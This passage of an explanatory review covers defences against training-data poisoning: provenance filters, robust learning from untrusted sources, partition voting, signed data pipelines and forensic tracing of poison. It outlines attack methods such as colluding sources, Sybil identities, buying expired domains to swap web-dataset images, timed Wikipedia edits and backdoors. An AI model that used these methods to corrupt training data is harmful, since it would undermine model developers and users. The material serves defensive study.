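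Rechecking raises the number of tests for k sources from the order of k to the order of k², since each of up to k deletions can trigger up to k new tests. For 12 devices, that means up to about 144 tests instead of 12, which is feasible for a small model. For 1,000 devices, it means up to a million. This estimate holds only if the defender deletes each source at most once. If sources can return, the defender needs a rule to avoid deleting and restoring the same one repeatedly, and the 2018 paper's main text does not give one.

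To save time, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest sorting the devices by how close their points lie to the shifted boundary and testing the closest first. Both attacks need points near the boundary, so the defender would probably reach B early, before wasting tests on the sources B protects. Sorting changes only the order of the tests, so it does not help if B passes.

### When every colluding source hides the others

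In the 2018 example, A shifts the boundary and B supplies the cover, which leaves B exposed. An attacker could instead have every source do both. Baracaldo and colleagues do not report testing this, or any attack with more than two colluding sources, but a small invented example shows what can happen.

Suppose 15 sensors measure a chemical, and each reading is labelled by whether the air was clean or polluted that day. The model sets a cut-off halfway between the average readings for clean and polluted days, and predicts pollution above it. Each sensor supplies eight readings for training and an identical eight for evaluation. In each set, each of the 12 honest sensors reads 0 on four clean days, 60 on two polluted days and 140 on two other polluted days. With honest data alone, the averages are 0 and 100, so the cut-off is 50 and the model makes no mistakes.

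The attacker controls the other three sensors. Each supplies six readings of 68 and two of 276, all on clean days. The average for clean days rises to 40 and the cut-off rises to 70, so the model misses every polluted day with a reading of 60, and these make up a quarter of the honest readings.

The defender tests one of the three bad sensors. Without that sensor's data, the average for clean days is 30 and the cut-off is 65. The table shows how both models perform on the evaluation data from the other 14 sensors.

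| Evaluation readings | Number | Correct with the sensor (cut-off 70) | Correct without it (cut-off 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, clean day, 0 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Honest, polluted day, 60 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, polluted day, 140 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Poisoned, clean day, 68 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Poisoned, clean day, 276 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 112 | 84 (75%) | 72 (64%) |

Deleting the sensor appears to lower accuracy by 11 percentage points, so the defender keeps it. The other two bad sensors pass for the same reason. Deleting an honest sensor moves the cut-off only to about 71, which changes no predictions, so the honest sensors pass too. The defender deletes nothing, and since only a deletion triggers a recheck, the repair never starts. Two bad sensors are enough to prevent any deletions if the attacker raises the extreme readings from 276 to 468.

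The example is idealised, because the attacker has to place the readings of 68 between two cut-offs only five units apart, and a random split of real data would blur both. But IBM's group assumes an attacker who has similar data and can rehearse, so the defender cannot rule out such an attack. The recheck may often work in practice, though it is not guaranteed to.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) analyses a procedure similar to the recheck for linear regression, in which the analyst removes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats. It proves that this finds the most influential pair even when the two points partly cancel each other's effects, but one condition is that the pair includes the point with the largest effect on its own. The recheck likewise needs at least one bad source that stands out by itself, and the sensor example has none.

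*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a related failure of methods that pick one point at a time and never reverse a choice. If an early pick does not belong to any of the best sets of the final size, the method cannot find any of those sets. A false-positive attack exploits this by getting the defender to delete an honest source early, so it makes sense that the recheck allows deleted sources to return.

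The defender can also test groups of sources. In the sensor example, deleting any two of the three bad sensors together raises accuracy on the remaining evaluation data from 75% to 92%, which exposes them. But the defender does not know how many sources are colluding, and although 15 sensors form only 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, they form 32,767 groups of all sizes. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) uses group deletion against accidental outliers in linear regression, combining a measure that copes well with masking and one that copes well with swamping. IBM's researchers do not report trying anything similar on sources.

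Outside information would help more. If an inspector visits one of the three bad sensors and finds the tampering, the defender can delete that sensor and retest the others. Deleting a second bad sensor then raises measured accuracy from 69% to 92%, so that sensor fails the test. The third remains, but the cut-off is now below 60 and the model classifies every honest reading correctly. A small trusted set would help less here. It would contain no misleading readings of 68, so no bad sensor could look useful, but deleting one would still show no gain in accuracy because the cut-off would stay above 60.

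### The experiment on fully untrusted data

The 2017 paper contains no experiment on Algorithm 2 beyond the logistic-regression example. In 2018 Baracaldo and colleagues tested the algorithm on telling 4 from 0 in MNIST images, using the same poisoning attack as in their test of Algorithm 1 on those digits. They raised the share of compromised devices from 8% to 17%, 25% and 33%, which matches one, two, three and four devices out of 12. RONI needs a trusted set, so they compared the filter only with no defence and with perfect detection.

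The filter made the final model more accurate when 8% or 17% of the devices were compromised. At 25% and 33%, it did no better than having no defence. The same paper reports gains on synthetic data with up to 70% of devices compromised when a trusted set is available.

Baracaldo and colleagues are inconsistent about how much poisoned data the filter can tolerate. In the related-work section they write that it can still help when 25% of the data are corrupted, but in the results section they write that it no longer helps once 25% are poisoned. The patent application claims an improvement only below 25%. The results section is probably more reliable because it describes the experiment directly, so the evidence supports the filter against two compromised devices out of 12, but not against three.

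Baracaldo and colleagues attribute the limit to poison in the evaluation set, which increases with the number of compromised devices. If only one device is compromised, step 4 removes all the poison from the evaluation set when the defender tests that device, so the remaining data are as good as a trusted set. If two are compromised, the evaluation set for either one still includes poison from the other, which is one of the 11 remaining devices. With three, it includes poison from two of the 11, or 18% of the evaluation data, and with four, from three of the 11, or 27%. All of this poison came from the same attack, so a model that has learned from one device's poison may well do better on the others'. The attacker could therefore get some of the benefit of collusion without planning it.

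The 25% figure is specific to this experiment and is not one of the proven limits that apply to any method without clean data. The results are averages of five runs, and the dataset was probably tiny. If it had 120 points, as in the other MNIST experiments, each device supplied ten images and each test's evaluation set contained about 55. A single image would then change accuracy by almost two percentage points, which is a lot when the defender deletes a source for any gain at all.

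As in the tests of Algorithm 1, the attack was not designed around the filter. It did not deliberately use one device to hide another, and the experiment did not include the recheck. An attacker who plans for the filter may need fewer devices than these results suggest. In the invented sensor example, two bad sensors out of 14 were enough, a smaller share than the 17% at which the filter still worked on MNIST.

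## What grouping data by source can guarantee

The version of IBM's filter that works without a trusted set stopped helping once a quarter of the devices were compromised, but that result comes from one small experiment on one method. Several groups of theorists have since worked out what any learner can gain from knowing which points share a source. In most of their models, the attacker controls a fixed share of the sources, sees everyone else's data and can submit any data. The results are encouraging as long as the honest sources resemble one another.

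### Learning a distribution from untrusted batches

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, start from a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. Each phone supplies too little text to learn from alone, and saboteurs may operate some of the phones. The learner wants to estimate p, the probability of each word on a finite list. Each source supplies a batch of at least m points, and a share α of the sources is corrupt. Every honest source draws its points independently from a distribution that differs from p by at most η, where the difference is the sum of the gaps in probability over all words. Qiao and Valiant prove that a learner can estimate p with an error of at most a constant times

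η + α/√m.

Their proof requires α to be below 1/900 and the number of sources to be at least on the order of (number of words + m)/α². They also prove that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. If all honest sources are identical (η = 0), no method can reliably get the error below α/√(2m), even with unlimited sources.

An example with invented numbers shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 1,000 phones each supply 400 instances of "good" followed by either "morning" or "night". The true share of "morning" is 50%, and an attacker controls 100 of the phones.

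If the company pools the data and discards the phone numbers, the attacker can raise the share of "morning" to 55% by sending only "morning". The company would see the same 55% if the true share were 61.1% and the attacker had sent only "night". However much data it collects, the company cannot tell these cases apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 5.6 percentage points in one of them.

If the company keeps the phone numbers, it can calculate the share of "morning" on each phone. On honest phones this share varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 points, so a phone that reports 100% is obviously corrupt. The company can use the median of these shares as its estimate. Even if all 100 corrupt phones report extreme values on the same side, the median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the honest phones, which is 0.35 points from the truth. With four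 times as much data per phone, the error would halve. Qiao and Valiant's lower limit on the error in this case is about 0.18 points, so the median is close to the best possible.

The median is enough for two words, but with a large vocabulary the small errors on each word add up. Qiao and Valiant therefore estimate the probability of every possible group of words and look for a distribution that fits all the estimates. A vocabulary of thirty words has more than a billion such groups. Their other algorithm avoids going through every group, but its running time grows exponentially with the batch size.

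### Faster algorithms

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a polynomial-time method. Honest sources should differ only by chance, so if a group of words has an average share q, its share should vary between them with variance q(1 − q)/m. The algorithm searches for a group of words whose variance is well above this. It then deletes sources at random, with higher probabilities for those furthest from the median, until the excess variance is small, and repeats the search. Each deleted source is corrupt with probability at least 95%.

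The theorem allows a fraction α of sources to be corrupt, up to 40%, and bounds the error by 100α√(log(1/α)/m) when each source supplies m points. Because of the constant 100, with 10% of sources corrupt, each source would need about 23,000 points before this guarantee became better than α, the error that an attacker can force on pooled data. The algorithm did much better in simulations. With 1,000 points per source and 200 possible values, it took a fraction of a second on a laptop and gave good estimates with up to 49% of sources corrupt. Jain and Orlitsky also placed the false data at various distances from the truth and reported the worst result, a harder test than IBM gave its filter. The attack worked best at a middle distance, because data far from the truth are easy to detect and data close to it do little harm.

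*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) presents an independently developed, slower algorithm that needs fewer sources when the distribution has a simple shape. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the approach to continuous data and to some simple classifiers.

The most recent result is in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, October 2026), which obtains the same error rate with an algorithm that can also hide any one person's whole batch. The paper also proves that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that learn only from approximate averages of the data, cannot avoid the extra factor √log(1/α) that separates the fast algorithms from Qiao and Valiant's bound. This is evidence that no fast algorithm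 can avoid it.

### Weighting sources with a small trusted set

A defender usually wants to train a model, and knowing how often each value occurs is not enough for that. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use a small trusted set to decide how much weight each source should have in training. They compare each source with the trusted set using a measure called the discrepancy:

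d(source, trusted) = the largest value of |error on source − error on trusted set|, over all models the learner could choose.

If some model does well on the trusted set and badly on sensor 17, the discrepancy is large and sensor 17 could mislead the learner. If every model does about equally well on both, training on the sensor's data is safe, even if its readings look unusual. For problems with two classes, the defender can estimate the discrepancy by flipping the labels in one of the two datasets and training a classifier on both, because a classifier that fits the combined data is right about the original labels in one dataset and wrong about them in the other.

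The defender then chooses weights w₁, …, w_N that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where dᵢ is the discrepancy of source i and mᵢ is its number of points. The first term favours sources that agree with the trusted set, and the second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. Suppose three sources supply 100 points each and have discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. With λ = 5, the third source gets less than 1% of the weight. With λ = 10 it gets 19%, and with a very large λ all three get a third. λ therefore sets the filter strength, with smaller values giving a stronger filter. Konstantinov and Lampert choose it by cross-validation on the trusted set, which means testing each value on trusted points held out from training.

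In their main experiment, they divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the trusted set and corrupted some of the others. They tried six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels and blurred images, on 85 yes-or-no questions such as whether the animal is black. That makes 510 combinations, or 85 when nothing is corrupt. The table shows the number of combinations in which the weighted method was clearly more accurate than two simple alternatives. In the rest, the methods were about equal.

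| Corrupt sources (of 59) | Combinations | Better than training on the trusted set alone | Better than training on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 84 | 0 |
| 10 | 510 | 505 | 115 |
| 30 | 510 | 487 | 370 |
| 50 | 510 | 442 | 468 |
| 59 | 510 | 0 | 484 |

The comparison with using the trusted set alone, which IBM's experiments lack, shows that untrusted sources are worth using even when 50 of 59 are corrupt. When all of them are corrupt, the method does no worse than using the trusted set alone. It can handle a corrupt majority because the trusted set helps it identify which sources to trust.

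The gains were smaller on Amazon reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Konstantinov and Lampert took each of 957 products in turn as the target, with 100 trusted reviews of it and 100 reviews of every other product. The weighted method misclassified 28.9% of reviews, compared with 30.1% when training on the trusted set alone and 31.2% when training on all the data together.

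None of the corruption came from an attacker trying to beat the method. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each point after seeing everyone else's data, because it assumes that each source draws its points at random from some distribution, however bad.

### Learning without a trusted set

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) allows for that stronger attacker and needs no trusted set. Its learner measures the discrepancy between every pair of sources, keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, and trains on the data from those it keeps. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, the learner keeps all the honest ones, because they are close to one another. It can keep a corrupt source only if that source is close to at least one honest source, in which case the corrupt source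 can do little harm.

This filter would catch the three colluding sensors that passed all of IBM's tests in the invented 15-sensor example. A cut-off of 50 classifies every honest reading correctly and every reading from the bad sensors wrongly, so the discrepancy between a bad sensor and an honest one is 100 percentage points, the largest possible. Each honest sensor agrees perfectly with 11 of the other 14, while each bad one agrees with only two. Pairwise comparison catches the bad sensors because it doesn't use the model they have distorted.

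Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, as each source supplies more data, the learner's error approaches that of the best available model. The proof requires honest sources that all draw from the same distribution, and a class of models for which a large enough sample measures the error of every model accurately at once. If N sources supply m points each and the attacker has fixed in advance which share α to corrupt, the extra error typically shrinks like

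1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m,

leaving out constants and logarithms. For ten sources with 1,000 points each, two of them corrupt, this comes to about 0.018, compared with 0.032 for an honest source that learns alone. An honest participant can therefore gain from sharing data even when some of the others are malicious. The learner does not need to know α.

No such result is possible for a single pooled dataset. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that, if an attacker can alter each point with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), however much data it has. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that eight honest sensors supply 1,000 readings each, and that a quarter of these, 2,000 in total, come from windy days and are labelled "polluted". Two corrupt sensors supply another 2,000 windy-day readings labelled "clean". In the pooled data, the windy-day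 labels are evenly split, and nothing shows which half is false. With the sensor numbers, the defender can see that eight sensors label windy days "polluted" and two label them "clean".

Limiting the attacker to certain sources doesn't help if the learner throws away the source labels. Konstantinov and colleagues prove this for any learner that merges the data first, however robust its training procedure. For some distributions, an attacker can push the learner's error above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 5%, no matter how much data there is.

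They also prove that each source must supply more data, and that adding sources is not enough. Suppose 1,000 sources supply 100 points each, and 100 of them are corrupt. An input that turns up once in 1,000 points will appear in only about 86 of the 900 honest sources. If all the corrupt sources include it with the wrong label, they outnumber the honest sources that contain it. Using ten times as many sources, with the same share corrupt, would leave the proportions unchanged. But with 1,000 points per source, about 570 honest sources would contain the input and could outvote the corrupt ones.

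The guarantee does not account for computing time. A thousand sources form almost 500,000 pairs, and computing the discrepancy for each pair requires a search over all possible models. For large neural networks, that search is impractical, and the known error bounds are usually too loose to be useful.

### Votes that a few sources cannot change

Voting gives a different kind of guarantee, which applies to one prediction at a time and works with neural networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into partitions, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a data point into a number, assigns each point to a partition. The assignment depends only on the point itself, so an attacker who adds one point affects one partition and at most one vote.

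Suppose 35 models predict clean air and 10 predict pollution. In the worst case, each poisoned point turns one vote for clean air into a vote for pollution. After 12 such changes, clean air still wins by 23 to 22, but a thirteenth reverses the prediction. In general, the prediction does not change if the number of poisoned points is at most half the winning margin, with a small adjustment for ties. The guarantee requires deterministic training, so that a partition with the same data always produces the same model.

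This protection covers only a limited number of poisoned points, so it is weak against a corrupt source. A sensor with several hundred readings could poison all 45 partitions. If the defender instead hashes the sensor number, all of a sensor's readings go into the same partition, and the sensor can change only one vote. The same 35 to 10 result then holds against 12 corrupt sensors, however many readings each sends.

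Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *FLCert* for federated learning, in which phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. They hash user IDs, which clients cannot change after registration. None of the papers discussed here applies the step to a central dataset divided by provenance signature, so extending it to one is an inference. The inference seems safe because the argument requires only deterministic training and a fixed partition for each source.

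In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, 100 of the 1,000 clients holding the MNIST digits were malicious. With 500 groups of about two clients each, the method classified 81% of test images correctly and guaranteed that no attack by 100 clients could change those results. Guarantees can be much weaker on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against only nine added or removed training images, compared with over 500 on MNIST.

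Voting also helps against the targeted attacks that IBM's filter and RONI tend to miss, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. However, the guarantee is only that the poison would not change the prediction, which could be wrong even without it. The vote also doesn't identify the corrupt sources.

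The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. More partitions allow larger margins but make each model less accurate. With only 12 devices there can be at most 12 partitions, and even a unanimous vote would withstand no more than five or six corrupt devices. This trade-off may be hard to improve on. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of that limit.

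### When honest sources differ

All these methods treat disagreement between sources as a sign of corruption, or become weaker when sources disagree. But honest sources also disagree, for example when sensors are at different sites or hospitals treat different patients.

In Qiao and Valiant's bound, honest sources' deviations from the target add a term, η, which doesn't shrink as sources supply more data. Kamath and colleagues' 2026 algorithm has a similar term. No algorithm can avoid this term in the worst case, where all honest sources deviate from the target in the same direction and the deviation can't be detected from the data.

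Differences between honest phones help the attacker even if they cancel out on average. Suppose the true share of "morning" varies between honest phones with a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance adds to this variation, so the standard deviation of the phones' reported shares is about 5.6 points, up from 2.5 with chance alone. The attack can then move the median by 0.78 points instead of 0.35. More text per phone would barely help, because the attack could still move the median by at least 0.70 points.

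The filter of Konstantinov and colleagues is more fragile, since their proof assumes that honest sources are identical. If a city has ten sensors in residential streets and five beside factories, the factory readings may be close to one another but far from the residential ones. The filter would then delete all five factory sensors, though they are honest and the regulator needs them most. Raising the threshold would keep them, but would also let in any poison that differs from the residential readings by no more than the factory readings do. Konstantinov and Lampert's weights have the same problem if the trusted readings all come from residential streets. Konstantinov and colleagues report a proof by Qiao that when the sources' inputs differ but the correct label for any given input does not, a learner can still find a good model for each source, but not a single good model for all of them.

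The guarantee for voting does not assume that the sources are similar, so it still holds when they differ. But models trained on different kinds of source will disagree more often, which reduces the vote margins and therefore the number of corrupt sources that a prediction can withstand.

Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study corruption together with differences between honest sources. They estimate a separate model for each source as well as a shared one. This limits the harm from honest differences, because the model for a source that is unlike the others can rely on that source's own data.

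Tian and colleagues also find a weakness in several popular methods, including those that give each source an outlier score and remove the worst. When the task is to estimate d averages at once, an attacker can cause an error of order α√(d/m) against these methods, while the theoretical minimum is of order α/√m. With 100 averages, that is ten times as much. This is probably because even an honest source's chance deviations in many directions add up to a large distance from the truth, so corrupt sources can stay within that distance while all pushing in the same direction. Tian and colleagues' method, much like Jain and Orlitsky's, looks for directions in which the sources vary too much as a group, and it nearly reaches the minimum in many settings. They prove the weakness only for estimating averages of normally distributed data, but IBM's filter also evaluates sources one at a time, so it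 may have a similar weakness.

Two further assumptions often fail in practice. The batch results assume that the points in a batch are independent, but readings that a sensor takes a minute apart are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them may be only as informative as a few dozen independent ones. The guarantees also assume a limit on the share or number of corrupt sources, which is hard to enforce where new accounts are free. Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones.

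## Signed training data and tracing poison after an attack

A provenance record is only useful if attackers can't rewrite it, and IBM's group assumed they couldn't. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes a way to secure the record. VAMP, their system at Microsoft, extends an earlier one that lets viewers check where a photograph or video came from, and applies the same methods to training data, training software and trained models.

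Signing training data relies on two standard tools, cryptographic hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256. Changing one label in the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. A digital signature ties the number to a person or device. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, confirms whose public key it is.

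### From dataset to trained model

In VAMP, a dataset goes through these steps:

1. The dataset's creator hashes the data and labels, either all at once or in chunks.
2. The creator lists the hashes in a manifest, a small file that also identifies the dataset, its format and any earlier datasets it derives from.
3. The creator signs the manifest and stores it inside the dataset, beside it or in an online database.
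4. For manifests in the online database, VAMP also writes the manifest or its hash to a ledger, a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.
5. Before training, the model's developer checks the signature on each manifest, recomputes the hashes and compares them. The developer does the same for the training software.
6. After training, the developer hashes the model and signs a manifest for it, which can point back to the manifests of the data.
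7. Before using the model, the user checks it against its manifest. If the test set has a manifest, the user checks that too.

The last check matters for IBM's filter as well, because its trusted set has to be free of tampering.

The pointers in step 6 let an investigator work backwards from a model to its sources. In an example from Stokes and colleagues, a developer adapts an older model, and the new model's manifest points to the original's. Similarly, a regulator who combines readings from 15 sensors could give the combined data a manifest that points to 15 others, each signed by one sensor. IBM's filter could then use the signer as its provenance feature. If the regulator signed only the combined file, the signature would protect the readings but would not show which sensor sent each reading.

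Neural networks complicate hash checking because they learn from small batches of examples. To check each batch as it loads, a developer needs a hash for that batch, but developers usually find the best batch size by trial and error. Stokes and colleagues conclude that the manifest may need a separate set of hashes for every size the developer might try.

The VAMP paper describes a web service but gives no measurements of the time or storage it needs. For the ledger's speed, it refers to the same team's paper on the earlier media system. Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since for a million examples, hashes for batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 would take up less than two megabytes in total. Getting every supplier to manage keys properly is probably harder.

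### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these data, so it exposes any change an outsider makes between signing and training. The data could still have been false when they were signed. Stokes and colleagues claim that, once hashes have authenticated the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured", but this is true only if integrity means that nothing has changed since signing.

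In the air-quality example, the sensor beside the factory would sign its misleading readings, and every later signature check would pass. Only testing that sensor's data as a group, or visiting the factory, can reveal the problem.

If an attacker steals a key or an account, the record names the wrong person, and VAMP offers little protection against this. Stokes and colleagues assume that the certificate authorities, the ledger, and every computer in the system are secure. They call this assumption reasonable because they designed VAMP with security as the main consideration, but that design does not protect a dataset creator whose laptop has malware on it. An attacker who gets in before step 1 can alter the data and let the creator sign them.

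IBM's filter can still remove a stolen account's data, but it also removes the owner's honest data unless the record shows which data came after the theft. The signer's timestamps aren't enough, because a thief can set the clock back. Stokes and colleagues point out that the ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrive. If the owner knows roughly when the theft happened, the defender could use that order to delete only the data that came later.

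The hardest case is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many identities. Each identity can have its own key and a valid certificate, and the signatures don't show that the same person controls them all. In the earlier example of 45 models voting on air quality, the prediction was safe against 12 corrupt sources, but if accounts are free, an attacker can exceed that limit by registering 13.

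To stop an attacker from creating many identities, the defender has to make each one hard to obtain, for example by inspecting each sensor site or requiring a payment card for each account, or else group accounts by something an attacker can't easily get many of. More cryptography doesn't solve this problem. Stokes and colleagues expect identity to be easier to establish for machine learning than for media, because there are far fewer datasets and models than photographs and videos. That is plausible for organisations that publish datasets, but less so for an app with a million anonymous users.

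### Web addresses that change hands

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only an index of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright prevent them from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is unsafe because the index fixes each address but not the image found there, so a user may train on an image that the maintainers never saw.

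An attacker can replace the images a dataset links to without breaking into a website, by buying domain names that expired when their owners stopped paying. The new owner decides what to show at the old addresses. A provenance record that lists only the domain would look the same before and after the sale. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier research had found that some attacks work with about that share of poison. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

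One recommended defense is to add a hash of each image to the index. The user's software then hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match. This stops the attack completely if the maintainers are honest and computed the hashes before anyone tampered with the images.

The cost is that harmless changes also alter the hash. A website that resizes its photographs or saves them in a new format will fail the check. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from a 2018 dataset with what they could download in 2023:

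| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and unchanged | 1.1 million |

The check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, almost all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep most of them. But Carlini and colleagues reject it because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the perceptual hash of the original.

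Hashes also don't protect against data that were already poisoned when the maintainers collected them. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, which many developers use as training text. Volunteers usually remove a malicious edit quickly, but if Wikipedia takes the snapshot before then, the edit stays in it, and a hash would only confirm that the snapshot is genuine. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have corrupted 6.5% of English articles in this way, though they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep the real figure well below that.

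Wikipedia could copy its articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when to edit them. About 89.5% of articles would then be safe from a random malicious edit, assuming the attacker doesn't use many accounts to keep restoring it. Wikipedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

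The web as a whole has no moderator and no trusted original to compare data with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users might accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, so the strength of this defence depends on how much websites cost.

### Official guidance and use in practice

In May 2025, the security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand recommended much of this in joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It advises organisations to track the origin of their data in a signed database that lets users add entries but not alter old ones. The original data should carry a signature, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Even a cropped or resized image should get a new entry if the organisation keeps it. The guidance also recommends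 that buyers of datasets and models consider requiring a formal certificate that the product contains no data known to be compromised.

The agencies recommend signed metadata for tracking images and other media, but add that it does not by itself show whether the content is true. They also accept that an organisation may need to delete old material from an otherwise permanent database. A defender could presumably drop a poisoned segment from training while keeping its record.

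*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance but does not require them to follow it.

Evidence of adoption is firmer for image datasets. When Carlini and colleagues began, only two of the ten datasets they studied came with hashes. For each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts could check the hashes. After they contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added hashes, including four versions of LAION. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind 75% of the download requests they observed. The response was quick, but it protects only people who use the option.

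### Merkle trees and quantum computers

The guidance recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Otherwise, someone could save today's signed records and use them to forge others once quantum computers are powerful enough. For this reason, Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, equips a system that identifies vehicles by sound with ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme from a standard that NIST published in 2024.

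Dahme protects the dataset with a Merkle tree. The software hashes each recording's identifier and label together with the hashes of its files. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any label changes the root, so the training program can check the root against a signed copy and stop if they differ. The tree also lets a user check one recording out of about 9,600 with only about 14 other hashes, instead of the whole dataset. Dahme gives no figures for running time.

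The paper also tests the attack the tree is meant to prevent. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, and the retrained model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme correctly points out that a model's failure on one class can't lower its overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. This also applies to IBM's filter.

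The figures are less convincing. If the original model recognised most trucks, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 percentage points, but it did not fall at all. The original model may have been bad at recognising trucks. A model that always answered "car" would have scored 84%. Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks in the largest version of the attack, but elsewhere puts the number of trucks in the training data at about 182. The paper is a preprint by a single author who works at a venture-capital firm, and its results need to be replicated.

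Dahme concludes that signed pipelines are among the few reliable defences against these attacks. But one attacker in the paper is a compromised company that supplies the labels. If that company delivers false labels before anyone builds the tree, the root will match and the signature will be valid. Dahme's own comparison of defences lists a simpler check, measuring accuracy separately for each class, that catches relabelling.

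### Tracing one failure back to its source

If poison gets past all these checks, the defender may first notice it when the deployed model makes a strange mistake. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to get from one such mistake to the training data that caused it. The investigator needs the model, all of its training data, the input that went wrong and the wrong answer. The steps are these:

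1. For each training point, estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that point.
2. Sort the points into two clusters, so that points with similar effects are together.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one cluster. This means training it a little further so that it gives every class the same probability on that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
4. Show the adjusted model the input that went wrong. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the cluster is innocent, so set it aside. Test the other cluster in the same way.
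5. Divide the remaining points into two clusters and repeat. When neither cluster turns out to be innocent, the points that remain are the suspected poison.

Step 4 works because poison has to compete with honest data. If the model forgets some honest data, the poison has more influence and the wrong answer becomes more likely. If it forgets the poison, the wrong answer disappears. In one test on small photographs, the original model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. This rose to about 98% without an innocent cluster and fell to about 0.1% without the poisoned one. (These are conversions from the average losses that Shan and colleagues report.)

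Like RONI and IBM's filter, this is a with-and-without test, but it measures the effect on the input that went wrong instead of on general accuracy. It can therefore find backdoors and other targeted attacks, which the earlier tests tend to miss. However, it can only be used after an attack has succeeded once and somebody has noticed.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures for each. In the table, precision is the percentage of flagged points that were poisoned, and recall is the percentage of poisoned points that were flagged. In the first four rows the attacker also changed labels, and in the rest the labels were correct.

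| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 99.5 | 98.9 | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace (2.6 million faces) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 209 |
| Glasses as trigger | 762 faces | 99.5 | 97.1 | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3 | 97.4 | 202 |
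| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.9 | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 programs | 99.2 | 98.2 | 58 |

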